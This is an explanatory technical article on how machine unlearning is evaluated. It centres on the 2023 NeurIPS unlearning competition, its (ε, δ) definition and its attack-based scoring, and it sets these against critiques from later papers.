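# Vincent Dumoulin and colleagues on the difficulty of evaluating machine unlearning

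## The competition and its definition of forgetting

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. The usual motive is a deletion request, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to erase their personal data. Erasing a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model is harder because whatever the model learned from that row is spread over millions of numerical parameters, called weights. Outsiders can sometimes detect this influence with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete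 models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts.

Deleting the data and training again from scratch solves the problem, but training a large model can take weeks, and deletion requests keep arriving. Unlearning researchers look for a faster method that adjusts the existing model.

### An age classifier and its deletion requests

In 2023, researchers from Google and several universities ran a public competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the competition's scenario, a classifier is trained to guess a person's age group from a photograph of their face, and some of the people photographed later ask for their data to be deleted. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) reported the results and the reasoning behind the evaluation.

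In machine unlearning, the photographs of the people who asked for deletion are called the *forget set*, and the remaining training photographs are the *retain set*. The *original model* was trained on both. An unlearning algorithm alters it to produce an *unlearned model*. The standard of perfect forgetting is the *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset built for detecting fake faces, whose creators included two of the competition's organisers, Jun Wan and Sergio Escalera. Each photograph had one of ten age-group labels. The organisers used 80% of the about 30,400 images for training. The forget set was roughly 2% of the training data, or a little under 500 photographs. The organisers put each person entirely in the forget set or entirely in the retain set, so the retrained model could not learn a "forgotten"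 face from the same person's other pictures. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, which reached 98.98% accuracy on the training set and 96.43% on test images. The forget set contained people from only two of the ten age groups, and the vast majority belonged to the most common one, which affects how far the results generalise.

The competition ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 11 September to 30 November 2023. The 1,338 participants came from 72 countries and formed 1,121 teams, which made 1,923 submissions. They sent in code and never saw the photographs, the original model or the retrained models. The organisers kept parts of the scoring method hidden so that nobody could tailor an algorithm to it. The score combined forgetting with accuracy, and submissions had to run within a time limit. For the final ranking, the organisers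 split the data into new forget and retain sets.

Vincent Dumoulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the competition paper's fifteen authors. Eleni Triantafillou led the work, and the authors present its arguments jointly. Dumoulin had previously worked on benchmarks for few-shot learning, where a model must learn new categories from a handful of examples. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which Dumoulin co-wrote, called the existing ways of assessing progress in that field lacking and offered a larger and more varied test. Two years later Dumoulin was the corresponding author of *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021), which dealt with two research communities that had worked on the same problem but measured success so differently that nobody could compare their methods. On a common benchmark,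 large models with ordinary fine-tuning beat the specialised few-shot methods on average, even on the few-shot researchers' own test.

When Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) introduced the competition in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, they complained that some unlearning papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to a retrained model, and others the error rate of membership inference attacks. The competition was meant to provide a common standard for evaluation.

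Researchers do not know how to measure, accurately and efficiently, how a given training example affected a deep network. Triantafillou and colleagues' central argument is that, because this is an open problem, so is measuring the influence that remains after unlearning. The organisers took this position before they received any submissions. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) describes designing a metric as just as much a research project as unlearning itself.

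Remaining influence can be detected without tracing anything through the network, so the argument is a little quick when stated that baldly. Anyone with enough computers can train models that never had the data and look for differences from the unlearned model. No one has solved how to do this with little computation, or how to judge from the unlearned model alone, which makes the word "efficiently" important in Dumoulin and colleagues' statement of the problem. Their evaluation uses the more computationally demanding method of comparing against retrained models. For that they needed a definition of "no different from a retrained model".

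### (ε, δ)-unlearning

The full training data is $D$ and the forget set is $S$, so the retain set is $D \setminus S$. The learning algorithm, with all its settings, is $\mathcal{A}$. It produces the original model $\mathcal{A}(D)$ from the full data and the retrained model $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ from the retain set. The unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ takes the original model, the forget set and the full data, and returns the unlearned model $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D)$.

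Both training and unlearning involve chance, so each produces a range of possible models with different probabilities. Let $R$ be any set of possible models. One might take, for instance, all the models that put a certain deleted photograph in the right age group with more than 99% confidence. The algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every such $R$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

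and

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

This means that no property may be much more common among retrained models than among unlearned ones, or the reverse. ε sets the allowed ratio, and δ adds a small absolute allowance. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, the allowed ratio $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2, so if 10% of retrained models are more than 99% confident about the photograph, between 5% and 20% of unlearned models may be. As ε and δ shrink towards zero, the two ranges of models become indistinguishable. The competition fixed δ at a small value and counted an algorithm as better if its ε was smaller.

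Both inequalities are needed to rule out cheating. An algorithm could flip a coin, retrain from scratch on heads and return the original model unchanged on tails. Any property of retrained models would then appear among its outputs at least half as often as it does among retrained models, so the algorithm would pass the upper inequality with ε = 0.69, even though half the time it forgets nothing. It would fail the lower inequality because its outputs include many models that retraining would almost never produce. Conversely, an algorithm whose outputs all resemble the same half of the retrained models would pass the lower inequality but fail the upper.

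A model can forget a face in this sense and still classify it correctly. Classifiers can guess the ages of people they have never seen, and the competition's retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly. An unlearned model that failed on all of those photographs would be easy to tell from a retrained one, and so would violate the definition. It could even expose the people concerned, since unusually low confidence on one face may suggest that somebody asked for its removal. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

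The definition compares whole distributions of models because there is no single correct retrained model to measure the unlearned model against. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and for a deep network this randomness leads to different end points, as Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues point out in the organisers' slides, *Machine Unlearning*. Two retrained models therefore differ from each other even though neither saw the forget set. Distance between weights is also a poor guide, because reordering a network's internal units can change its weights without changing its predictions.

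Unlearning also cannot be defined as fitting the retain set as well as possible when a network has more than enough parameters to fit its data perfectly. As Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) explain in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, the original model may already fit the retain set perfectly, so it would count as unlearned without any change. The age classifier is close to this situation, with nearly 99% accuracy on its training data.

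The strictest case of the definition, ε = δ = 0, is called *exact unlearning*, and it requires the unlearned and retrained models to have exactly the same distribution. For simple models, this can take very little computation. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model that is just an average. If the training data are the ages 20, 30, 40 and 50, the model is 35. Forgetting the 50 means subtracting its share, 12.5, and multiplying the result by 4/3, which gives 30, the average of the other three ages.

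The only known way to unlearn exactly in deep networks is to retrain, wholly or in part. Some systems split the data among several sub-models so that a deletion request requires retraining only those that used the deleted data. This saves no work if the requests are spread over all the sub-models, and it may make the system less accurate. The competition therefore focused on *approximate* unlearning, using methods that run much faster than retraining but whose ε is generally unknown.

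### How it differs from differential privacy

The two inequalities come almost unchanged from differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the distribution of trained models. Ginart and colleagues applied the idea to data deletion in 2019, and Sekhari and colleagues developed it two years later. Differential privacy limits the influence of every example in advance, whereas unlearning has to deal only with the forget set, and only after a deletion request.

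A stronger form, group-level differential privacy, covers the addition or removal of up to $k$ examples at once:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in R] + \delta$$

for every $R$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by at most $k$ examples. Suppose a training algorithm satisfies this and the forget set has no more than $k$ members. Then $D$ and $D \setminus S$ are such a pair, and since the guarantee holds with either of them in either place, it gives two inequalities. Those are the inequalities of (ε, δ)-unlearning for an algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ that hands back the original model unchanged. A model trained this way needs no unlearning step at all. It never depended enough on any group of $k$ people for their removal to matter.

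A differential privacy guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for single examples becomes $k$ε for groups of $k$, because one can remove the examples one at a time and multiply the ratios. Even a very strict ε of 0.01 per photograph comes to almost 5 for a forget set the size of the one in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, which allows a ratio of up to about $e^{5}$, or 150. To protect the whole group usefully, training has to suppress each example's influence so heavily that accuracy suffers. The organisers remark that differential privacy may be overkill for someone who only needs unlearning.

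Sekhari and colleagues proved that unlearning can offer a better trade-off than differential privacy when the loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. They asked how many of $n$ training examples one can delete from a model with $d$ parameters before its performance on new data drops below a fixed level. Differentially private training that ignores which examples are being deleted allows on the order of $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions, while an algorithm that uses the deleted examples allows on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 parameters, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants. The proof does not cover deep networks, so the hope that unlearning offers a better trade-off there rests on experiments.

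The competition's definition is also weaker than earlier ones in unlearning theory. Sekhari and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset of a given size and every deletion request up to a given number, including requests an adversary chooses. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, and say they did so to match the competition's setup. This makes the definition testable, since nobody can run experiments on every possible dataset, but a small ε then applies only to those particular people's photographs. An algorithm that forgets faces from the most common age group could still do badly on someone from a rare one, where each photograph probably has more influence on the model. The new division that the organisers used for the final ranking does little to address this, because they gave it the same properties as the old one.

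### When the forget set shaped the training recipe

All of these definitions treat the training recipe $\mathcal{A}$ as given. In practice, engineers use data to choose the recipe's settings, called hyperparameters. They try several learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), keep the one that works best, and make similar choices about how long to train or which examples to include. If the photographs in the forget set helped to decide these settings, they still influence a model retrained with the same recipe on the retain set, even though that model is supposed to be the standard of perfect forgetting.

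*Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning*, by Sepahvand, Dumoulin, Triantafillou and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, raised this case in May 2024, a month before the competition report. Triantafillou and Dziugaite, like Dumoulin, also worked on the competition. The age classifier itself shows how unclear the boundary of a recipe can be. Its training weighted each age group by how rare the group was in the training set. If computing those weights is part of $\mathcal{A}$, retraining computes them again without the forget set. If somebody computed them once and wrote them into the recipe as constants, they still reflect the deleted people's data. The effect would be tiny at 2% of the data, but the definition doesn't settle which comparison is proper.

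One could insist on redoing every choice without the forget set. That would be very hard to verify, since it needs a model whose whole development was free of the deleted data. Sepahvand and colleagues instead adopt a relaxed notion that they credit to Dziugaite, Haghifam and Roy (2024), called *relative unlearning*. It starts from a family of learning algorithms $\mathcal{A}_\lambda$, one for each choice of settings $\lambda$, and a rule $\hat{\lambda}$ that picks the settings by looking at the data. An algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ is an (ε, δ)-unlearner relative to that family and that rule if, once $\hat{\lambda}(D)$ is given, the distributions of

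$$\mathcal{A}_{\hat{\lambda}(D)}(D \setminus S) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_{\hat{\lambda}(D)}(D), S)$$

satisfy the same two inequalities as before. Both sides keep the settings chosen with the full data. Influence that passed through the choice of settings is excused, and only influence through training itself counts. In another respect the definition is stricter than the competition's, because it must hold for all datasets and for every forget set drawn from the data whose permission may change.

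The paper applies the definition to *transfer unlearning*. A developer wants to adapt a model pretrained on images whose use is settled to a new task, but the owners of the new task's images may later withdraw permission to train on them. The proposed method uses those images only to search a permanently available collection for similar pictures, then trains on these substitutes with the new task's labels. In the notation above, the choice of substitutes is the setting $\hat{\lambda}(D)$, and the unlearning algorithm does nothing, since the model never trained on the revocable images. The two models being compared are therefore identical, so relative unlearning is exact. Unlearning is not exact under the ordinary definition, because without the deleted images the search might have picked different substitutes.

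Using substitute pictures from ImageNet, a large general image collection, the method was nearly as accurate as training on the real images for pet breeds and a set of everyday objects. It did not help with house numbers or aerial scenes, and it generally helped more when ImageNet resembled the collection of real images.

How much such a model has forgotten depends entirely on the rule $\hat{\lambda}$, and Sepahvand and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule determines how strict the definition is. In the extreme, one could declare the finished weights of the original model to be a "setting". The learning algorithm would then return those weights whatever data it received, and exact relative unlearning would hold even though every trace of the forget set remained. So a claim of relative unlearning means little until one knows which influences the rule allows to remain, and whether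 the people who asked for deletion would accept them.

Sepahvand and colleagues imagine a data owner who forbids direct training on their data but allows indirect uses such as validation, so that they can still benefit from systems developed with people like them in mind. The privacy-style definition is too strict for that agreement because it forbids an influence the owner has permitted. More generally, they think both the definition and the metric should fit the application. They leave open how private their own method is, and they add that exact retraining has a privacy weakness too. An attacker who holds the model from before and after a deletion can compare the two and learn about the removed data, which isn't possible if the model never changes.

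Triantafillou and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that the competition's definition suits every use of unlearning. Someone trying to undo the damage from mislabelled training data, for instance, wants the damage gone, and it may not matter whether the model resembles a retrained one. As far as Sepahvand and colleagues knew in 2024, there was also no legal standard yet for when a trained model complies with a deletion request. People who want their faces removed from an age classifier are concerned with privacy, so (ε, δ)-unlearning is a reasonable thing for them to ask for. But it is hard to check whether they got it, because for most unlearning methods on deep networks theory does not give a value for ε, and one has to estimate it from the models' behaviour.

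## Estimating epsilon from attacks on model outputs

If unlearned and retrained models are nearly indistinguishable, nobody should be able to guess reliably which kind a given model is. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore try to tell the two kinds apart and calculate from their success how large ε must be.

A guessing rule can go wrong in two ways. It can take an unlearned model for a retrained one, which the organisers call a false positive, or a retrained model for an unlearned one, a false negative. Let FPR and FNR be the rates of these two errors, and let $R$ be the set of models that the rule labels "retrained". An unlearned model falls in $R$ with probability FPR, and a retrained model with probability 1 − FNR. The first inequality of (ε, δ)-unlearning then becomes

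$$1 - \mathrm{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta,$$

and the second, applied to the models outside $R$, becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} + \delta.$$

Solving both for ε gives the smallest value compatible with the observed errors:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \right\}.$$

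If a rule rarely makes either error, ε must therefore be large. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved the corresponding result for differential privacy in 2015, and researchers who audit private training methods use it in the same way.

### One number for each model and photograph

The organisers produce N unlearned models and N retrained models, changing the random seed each time. N was 512 in the competition and 1,024 in most of the later analysis.

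The organisers' attacks examine the models' outputs, although an attack could in principle use their weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a few hundred models are very little data from which to learn a rule in so many dimensions. The organisers also cite earlier work in which access to the weights did not always improve an attack. Each model receives a photograph from the forget set and assigns some probability $p$ to the correct age group, which the organisers convert into $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. This conversion, called logit scaling, spreads out the values that crowd together near 1 and makes their distribution look more like a bell curve.

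Reducing a model to one number discards information, so traces of the forget set may remain in the weights or in the other nine probabilities without affecting the estimate.

Each photograph now has N numbers from unlearned models and N from retrained ones. The organisers compare them one photograph at a time because some faces are much harder to classify than others. If nearly every model gives one face a value around 5 and another a value around 0, a shift of 1 on either face is easy to see when the faces are compared separately but could be missed if the numbers are pooled. Separate values for each photograph also show when two algorithms with the same overall ε fail on different people.

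The simplest attack picks a threshold and assigns every output above it to whichever group of models has the higher median, and every output below it to the other group. This works badly when the two groups have similar centres but different spreads. Suppose the retrained models' outputs range from 0 to 6, while the unlearned models' outputs cluster around 3. No single threshold separates them well, but a rule that labels everything between 2.5 and 3.5 "unlearned" does much better. The organisers found real cases like this, so they added attacks with two thresholds, which assign the outputs in between to the more sharply peaked group. They try many thresholds and pairs of thresholds, and keep the largest ε that any of them yields. Rules with three or more thresholds could separate the samples still better, but they might only be fitting chance patterns in those samples.

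### From error rates to forgetting quality

Suppose the strongest attack on one photograph has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, and δ is 0. The two terms in the formula are ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5 = 1.50 and ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 = 2.08. The per-example ε is the larger of the two, 2.08.

The organisers convert each example's ε into points using bins of width 0.5. According to the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's technical report of August 2023, an ε from 0 up to 0.5 earns 1 point, and each further bin earns half as much as the one before. An ε of 2.08 falls in the fifth bin and earns 0.0625 points. The formula in the 2024 paper is off by one bin and would award 2 points in the best case. Forgetting quality (F) is the average number of points over the forget set.

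The number of models limits the values ε can take. With 512 of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512. If both rates have that value, ε is ln 511, or about 6.2, so the organisers used 13 bins ending at 6.5. They set ε to infinity when an attack makes no errors, and discard the attack when exactly one of its error rates is zero, assuming that more models would have revealed some errors. Discarding these attacks usually matters little if the search includes nearby thresholds. Suppose half the unlearned outputs lie above a threshold and no retrained output does. Lowering the threshold until one retrained output lies above it gives an ε of at least ln 256, or about 5.5, which still indicates very poor unlearning.

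F is an average over the photographs in the forget set, not an estimate of the ε in the definition. That ε has to cover every difference between the two distributions of models, so it must be at least as large as the true ε for the worst photograph. The organisers considered reporting the maximum, but worried that it would be too pessimistic and would hardly separate the algorithms, many of which do similarly badly in the worst case. Averaging makes the ranking more informative but gives less weight to protecting each individual. With nearly 500 photographs in the forget set, complete failure on one lowers F by only about 0.002.

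Some photographs were hard for all twelve unlearning methods, and others were easy for all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues added up each photograph's ε over the twelve methods. The largest ε they observed for a single method was about 6, so the sum could reach roughly 72, and a few photographs came close to that. But the hardest photographs for the two methods with the highest F, one by Sebastian Oleszko and one by a team called Forget, did not overlap much, so the difficulty depends partly on the method.

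*When unlearning is free* (2025) reused the organisers' published code on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs. F showed no discernible difference between models trained with and without the examples that had little influence.

### Points lost by chance

Keeping the strongest of many attacks has a drawback, because some attacks look strong by luck. A calculation that the organisers do not give, but that follows from their formula, shows how little luck it takes. Suppose the unlearned models have the higher median, and 3 of their 512 outputs exceed some threshold while only 1 of the 512 retrained outputs does. The attack labels everything above the threshold "unlearned". It is nearly useless, since it misses 509 of the 512 unlearned models, yet the formula gives

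$$\ln\frac{3/512}{1/512} = \ln 3 = 1.10.$$

The photograph drops to the third bin and scores 0.25 points instead of 1. If the two distributions were identical, exactly three of the four highest outputs would come from unlearned models about a quarter of the time. This can also happen among the lowest outputs, or at other thresholds. Even perfect unlearning can therefore lose points, and the number lost depends on which thresholds the search includes.

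Triantafillou and colleagues checked for this by choosing each attack on one set of 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models and scoring it on a fresh set of the same size. They also smoothed the fresh distributions, because an attack chosen on the first set might have a zero error rate on the second. F rose somewhat for the algorithms they compared, as one would expect if the original attacks had succeeded partly by chance, but the ranking stayed the same. Some of the increase may have come from the smoothing, which tends to make distributions overlap more.

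A more cautious method would calculate ε from confidence limits on the error rates, giving a value that is very probably no higher than the true one. The organisers described this option in 2023 but mainly used plain estimates to save computation. Their check gives more support for using F to rank algorithms than for taking a particular ε literally.

### What a failed attack proves

Chance can make the estimate of ε too high, and a weak attack makes it too low. Although a successful attack is evidence that the models differ, a weak one can fail even when they do. Triantafillou and colleagues accept this, so they search for the strongest attack on each photograph, but only among rules that apply one or two thresholds to a single output.

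The objection is worth taking seriously because weak attacks have made unlearning methods look more private than they were, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Jamie Hayes and Triantafillou worked on both this study and the competition. The attacks then common in unlearning research applied one rule to all examples. Hayes and colleagues compared the best of these with U-LiRA, which fits a separate rule to each example.

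They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each network then unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. The attacks had to distinguish forgotten images from images never used to train the model, so guessing would be right half the time. Before unlearning, both attacks were more than 85% accurate. After unlearning with the two best methods, the common attack's accuracy fell below 60%, while U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was then two to three times as large as the common attack's.

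For every unlearning method, some forgotten images became easier to identify. After one method, NegGrad+, the attack also worked better on nearly 70% of the retained images from that class. Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, on invented personal details and false answers, then tried to make it unlearn them. U-LiRA's accuracy on both kinds of text never fell below 80%.

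*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that testing randomly chosen examples understates the leakage, because models memorise some examples much more than others. Any average, including F, has this problem.

The competition's attacks are also tailored to each example, so the main criticism applies to older evaluations. The one advantage of the competition's attacks over U-LiRA is that they use thresholds, which don't require assuming that outputs follow a bell curve. U-LiRA makes that assumption, so it may work poorly against an algorithm whose outputs are distributed differently.

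Hayes and colleagues found that both attacks ranked the unlearning methods similarly, so an attack that needs little compute may be enough for ranking. The organisers' comparison gives less support for this. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a model's losses on the forget set from its losses on test photographs, and measured how far its accuracy on unlearned models differed from its accuracy on retrained ones. They used 500 models of each kind for every method. The leading competition entries again beat plain fine-tuning on the retain set, but they ranked differently than they had by F, where Oleszko's entry was well ahead. The uncertainty was too large to establish how the two measures are related.

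### Calibrating the attacker

Even a strong attack's success has to be compared with a reference point, because an attack can do better or worse than guessing even against a retrained model. Forgotten and test images may differ by chance, or the attack may be biased towards certain images. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025), first released in 2024 as *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, criticises the common practice of using an attack's raw success as a score. In one of its comparisons, which used models trained with a loose differential privacy guarantee, retraining scored 0.479 on a measure where higher is supposed to mean better forgetting. Four approximate methods scored slightly higher, even though nothing can forget better than retraining.

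Their remedy is a game that starts by splitting the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. An attacker receives the unlearned model and some examples, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's *advantage* is how often they answer "forget set" when the examples come from the forget set, minus how often they give that answer when the examples come from the test set. Tu and colleagues average this over all possible splits and then take the absolute value. An algorithm's score is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient attacker can achieve.

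They proved that every attacker has zero advantage against retraining. Each split has a mirror image in which the forget and test sets are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so it has the same distribution in both cases. If an attacker tends to call blurry images "forgotten" and has an advantage of 0.1 on one split because its forget set is blurrier, the attacker's advantage on the mirror image is -0.1, and the average is zero.

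Nobody can run every split, so the practical version, the SWAP test, uses one random split and its mirror image. Two unrelated splits would not work, because Tu and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, some attacker then has a perfect advantage even against retraining.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data to forget, retraining scored 0.993. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), scored 0.888. It shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. The original model still scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute this last score partly to the weakness of existing attacks. The attacks they used do not fit a separate rule to each example. Their theorem fixes the score for perfect forgetting, but a method that forgets little can still score well if the attack is weak.

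Tu and colleagues say the competition's metric also lacks the zero-advantage guarantee. They did not test the metric, because fitting attacks to every forgotten example takes too long. Their criticism is right for finite samples, as the three-to-one split shows. But if retraining were compared with itself using unlimited models, every attack's error rates would add up to 1, so ε would be exactly 0 and F would be 1.

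### Attackers with more information

The competition's attacks use only a model's output on one photograph. But in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the original model, the training data and the forget set, and asked it to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. An unlearning method passes only if the attacker's success rate is at most negligibly above 50%.

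Four methods failed this test on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. In 128 trials for each size of forget set, the attacker's success rate was always above 60%, and it rose with the size of the set. It reached 100% when the forget set was an entire class. With 1,000 images to forget, it was also 100% against certified deep unlearning, a method with theoretical guarantees, at every noise level tested.

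One of the two attacks measured how far a model's predictions had moved from the original model's. Unlearned models generally stayed much closer to the original than retrained ones did. The other used a membership inference attack, whose score researchers also use to judge unlearning methods. The methods often pushed this score below the level for retrained models, which made the unlearned models recognisable.

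This is a very demanding standard. Brimhall and colleagues proved that no deterministic unlearning algorithm can meet it when training is random. An attacker can run the algorithm on the original model and check which of the two models matches the result. A match reveals that someone ran the algorithm, but not necessarily anything about the deleted images. Similarly, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that distinguishing unlearned models from retrained ones does not show that unlearning failed in the ordinary sense. It proposes instead comparing the unlearned models' distance from retrained models with their distance from the original. This would give credit for partial forgetting, but a method could do well on it and still have a large ε.

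Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) proved in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one on all the data while its *representations*, the values in the layer just before the output, differ. Such a difference need not be worrying, because doubling all those values and halving the weights applied to them leaves the outputs unchanged and adds no information about the forget set. But the similarity measure in their experiments, centred kernel alignment, ignores such rescaling.

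Using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, they removed a whole class and compared each unlearned model's representations of it with those of ten retrained models. Another retrained model had a similarity of 0.800, and the original model had 0.580. The unlearning methods SSD, SCRUB and Amnesiac scored 0.603, 0.517 and 0.087 respectively, although all three had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class. By this measure, the SSD model was barely closer to the retrained models than the original was.

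The difference sometimes made the forgotten class easier to relearn. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five examples of the class and counted how many passes through them each model needed to reach 90% test accuracy on it. SSD models took 25 to 35 passes, while seven of the ten retrained models took 44 to 48 and the other three never reached 90%. But Amnesiac models, whose representations were the least like a retrained model's, did not recover the class at all. A mismatch inside the network therefore doesn't reliably show that someone can recover the deleted information.

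These experiments also don't show that a method with a high F would have the same problem. Yong and colleagues judged outputs by accuracy and an ordinary membership inference attack, and even that attack gave 4.2% for Amnesiac against 26.3% for retraining. So Amnesiac's outputs already differed from a retrained model's, and the competition's comparison of individual outputs might well have detected the difference. The theorem covers the harder case, in which the outputs match completely and no attack on them could tell the models apart.

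## Combining forgetting with accuracy in one score

F depends only on how the models treat the forget set. An algorithm could match the retrained models on those 500 or so photographs and still guess everyone else's age badly, so the organisers multiply F by two accuracy ratios:

$$\text{Final score} = F \times \frac{\mathrm{RA}_U}{\mathrm{RA}_R} \times \frac{\mathrm{TA}_U}{\mathrm{TA}_R}$$

RA is accuracy on the retain set and TA is accuracy on test images. The subscript U marks the average over the unlearned models, and R marks the average over the retrained ones. Retraining would score 1, minus any loss due to chance.

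Algorithms had to meet a time limit, but beating it did not raise their score. The organisers rejected any algorithm that took more than about 20% of the time needed to retrain, although the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues put the limit at 10%. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition explained in 2023 that approximate unlearning forgets imperfectly, so it is worth using only if it is much faster than retraining. On Kaggle, an entry had eight hours to unlearn 512 models, or about 56 seconds for each.

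Suppose one method has an F of 0.12 and keeps 90% of the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set and 92% on test images. It scores 0.12 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.0994. A second method has an F of 0.10 but keeps 99.5% and 99%, and scores 0.0985. The first method scores slightly higher, though most people would rather use the second one's classifier.

The formula is much more sensitive to forgetting than to accuracy. If every photograph moves down one bin of ε, F doubles (photographs already in the lowest bin can't move down). Losing a tenth of the test accuracy lowers the score by only a tenth. To cancel out a doubling of F, a method would have to lose half its accuracy on one of the two sets, or 29% of it on each. Accuracy ratios also understate the increase in errors. When test accuracy falls from 96% to 86%, the score drops by about a tenth, but the classifier makes more than three times as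 many errors.

The organisers describe the ratios as a penalty for accuracy below that of retraining, but the formula has no cap, so a ratio above 1 raises the score. In *An experimental study to compare the performance of machine unlearning methods*, Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025) reran the top five entries, and in one test two of them reached 98.1% accuracy on test images, against 94.4% for retraining. This raises their scores by 4%, even though the higher accuracy is a difference from the retrained model. Shibata and colleagues thought it debatable how to treat such cases.

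In 2023 the organisers admitted that any single score is "unavoidably lossy", and said they needed one partly because Kaggle was hosting the competition. For example, two methods could both score 0.1 with results that people who had asked for deletion would see as very different. One method could forget a tenth of the photographs almost perfectly and the rest not at all, with no loss of accuracy. The other could leave every photograph with an ε between 1.5 and 2, while test accuracy drops by a fifth.

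Triantafillou and colleagues list three other ways of combining the measurements:

- *Average Gap* takes the absolute difference between unlearned and retrained accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and averages the three.
- The *Adaptive Unlearning Score* combines accuracy on the forget set with the test accuracy lost relative to the original model.
- *Tug of War*, which Triantafillou (2024), in *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, calls a simple metric, rewards accuracy close to retraining's on all three sets.

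Average Gap and Tug of War penalize accuracy above the retrained model's, which fits the definition of unlearning better than the competition's ratios do. But in the forms described here, all three use a much cruder measure of forgetting than F, namely accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues don't claim to know which combination is best, and say the field has hardly discussed the question.

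### Erase, then repair

The organisers' baseline was fine-tuning, which means training the original model a little longer on the retain set alone and relying on it to forget the rest. About 40% of the leaderboard beat it. Triantafillou and colleagues then compared seven of the top eight entries (they could not reproduce the fifth) with fine-tuning and five published methods:

- *NegGrad+* trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set at the same time.
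- *SCRUB* trains a copy of the original model to agree with it on the retain set and disagree on the forget set.
- *Random Label* trains on the forget set with random labels, then on the retain set with the true ones.
- *SalUn* does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- *L1 Sparse* fine-tunes with a penalty on large weights.

Several competition entries beat the published methods on both F and the final score.

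Most entries first damage the model to remove what it learned from the forget set, then repair its accuracy by training on the retain set. The winning team, Fanchuan, first pushed the model's predictions for the forget set towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. It then alternated between making the outputs for forget-set and retain-set photographs less alike and training normally on the retain set. Kookmin, which came second, looked for weights that training on either set would change in similar directions, on the theory that training on the retain set would otherwise keep restoring what the model should forget. It reset 30% of the weights in the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and retrained the remaining convolutional weights at a tenth of the speed.

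Sebastian Oleszko's fourth-place entry, which the organisers call "Sebastian", is the simplest of these. It resets the 99% of weights closest to zero, then fine-tunes on the retain set with an extra loss term that keeps the model's confidence in its predictions close to the original's. It doesn't use the forget set. Because it keeps only 1% of the original weights, the method is close to a short retraining from scratch, which may be why its outputs resemble a retrained model's.

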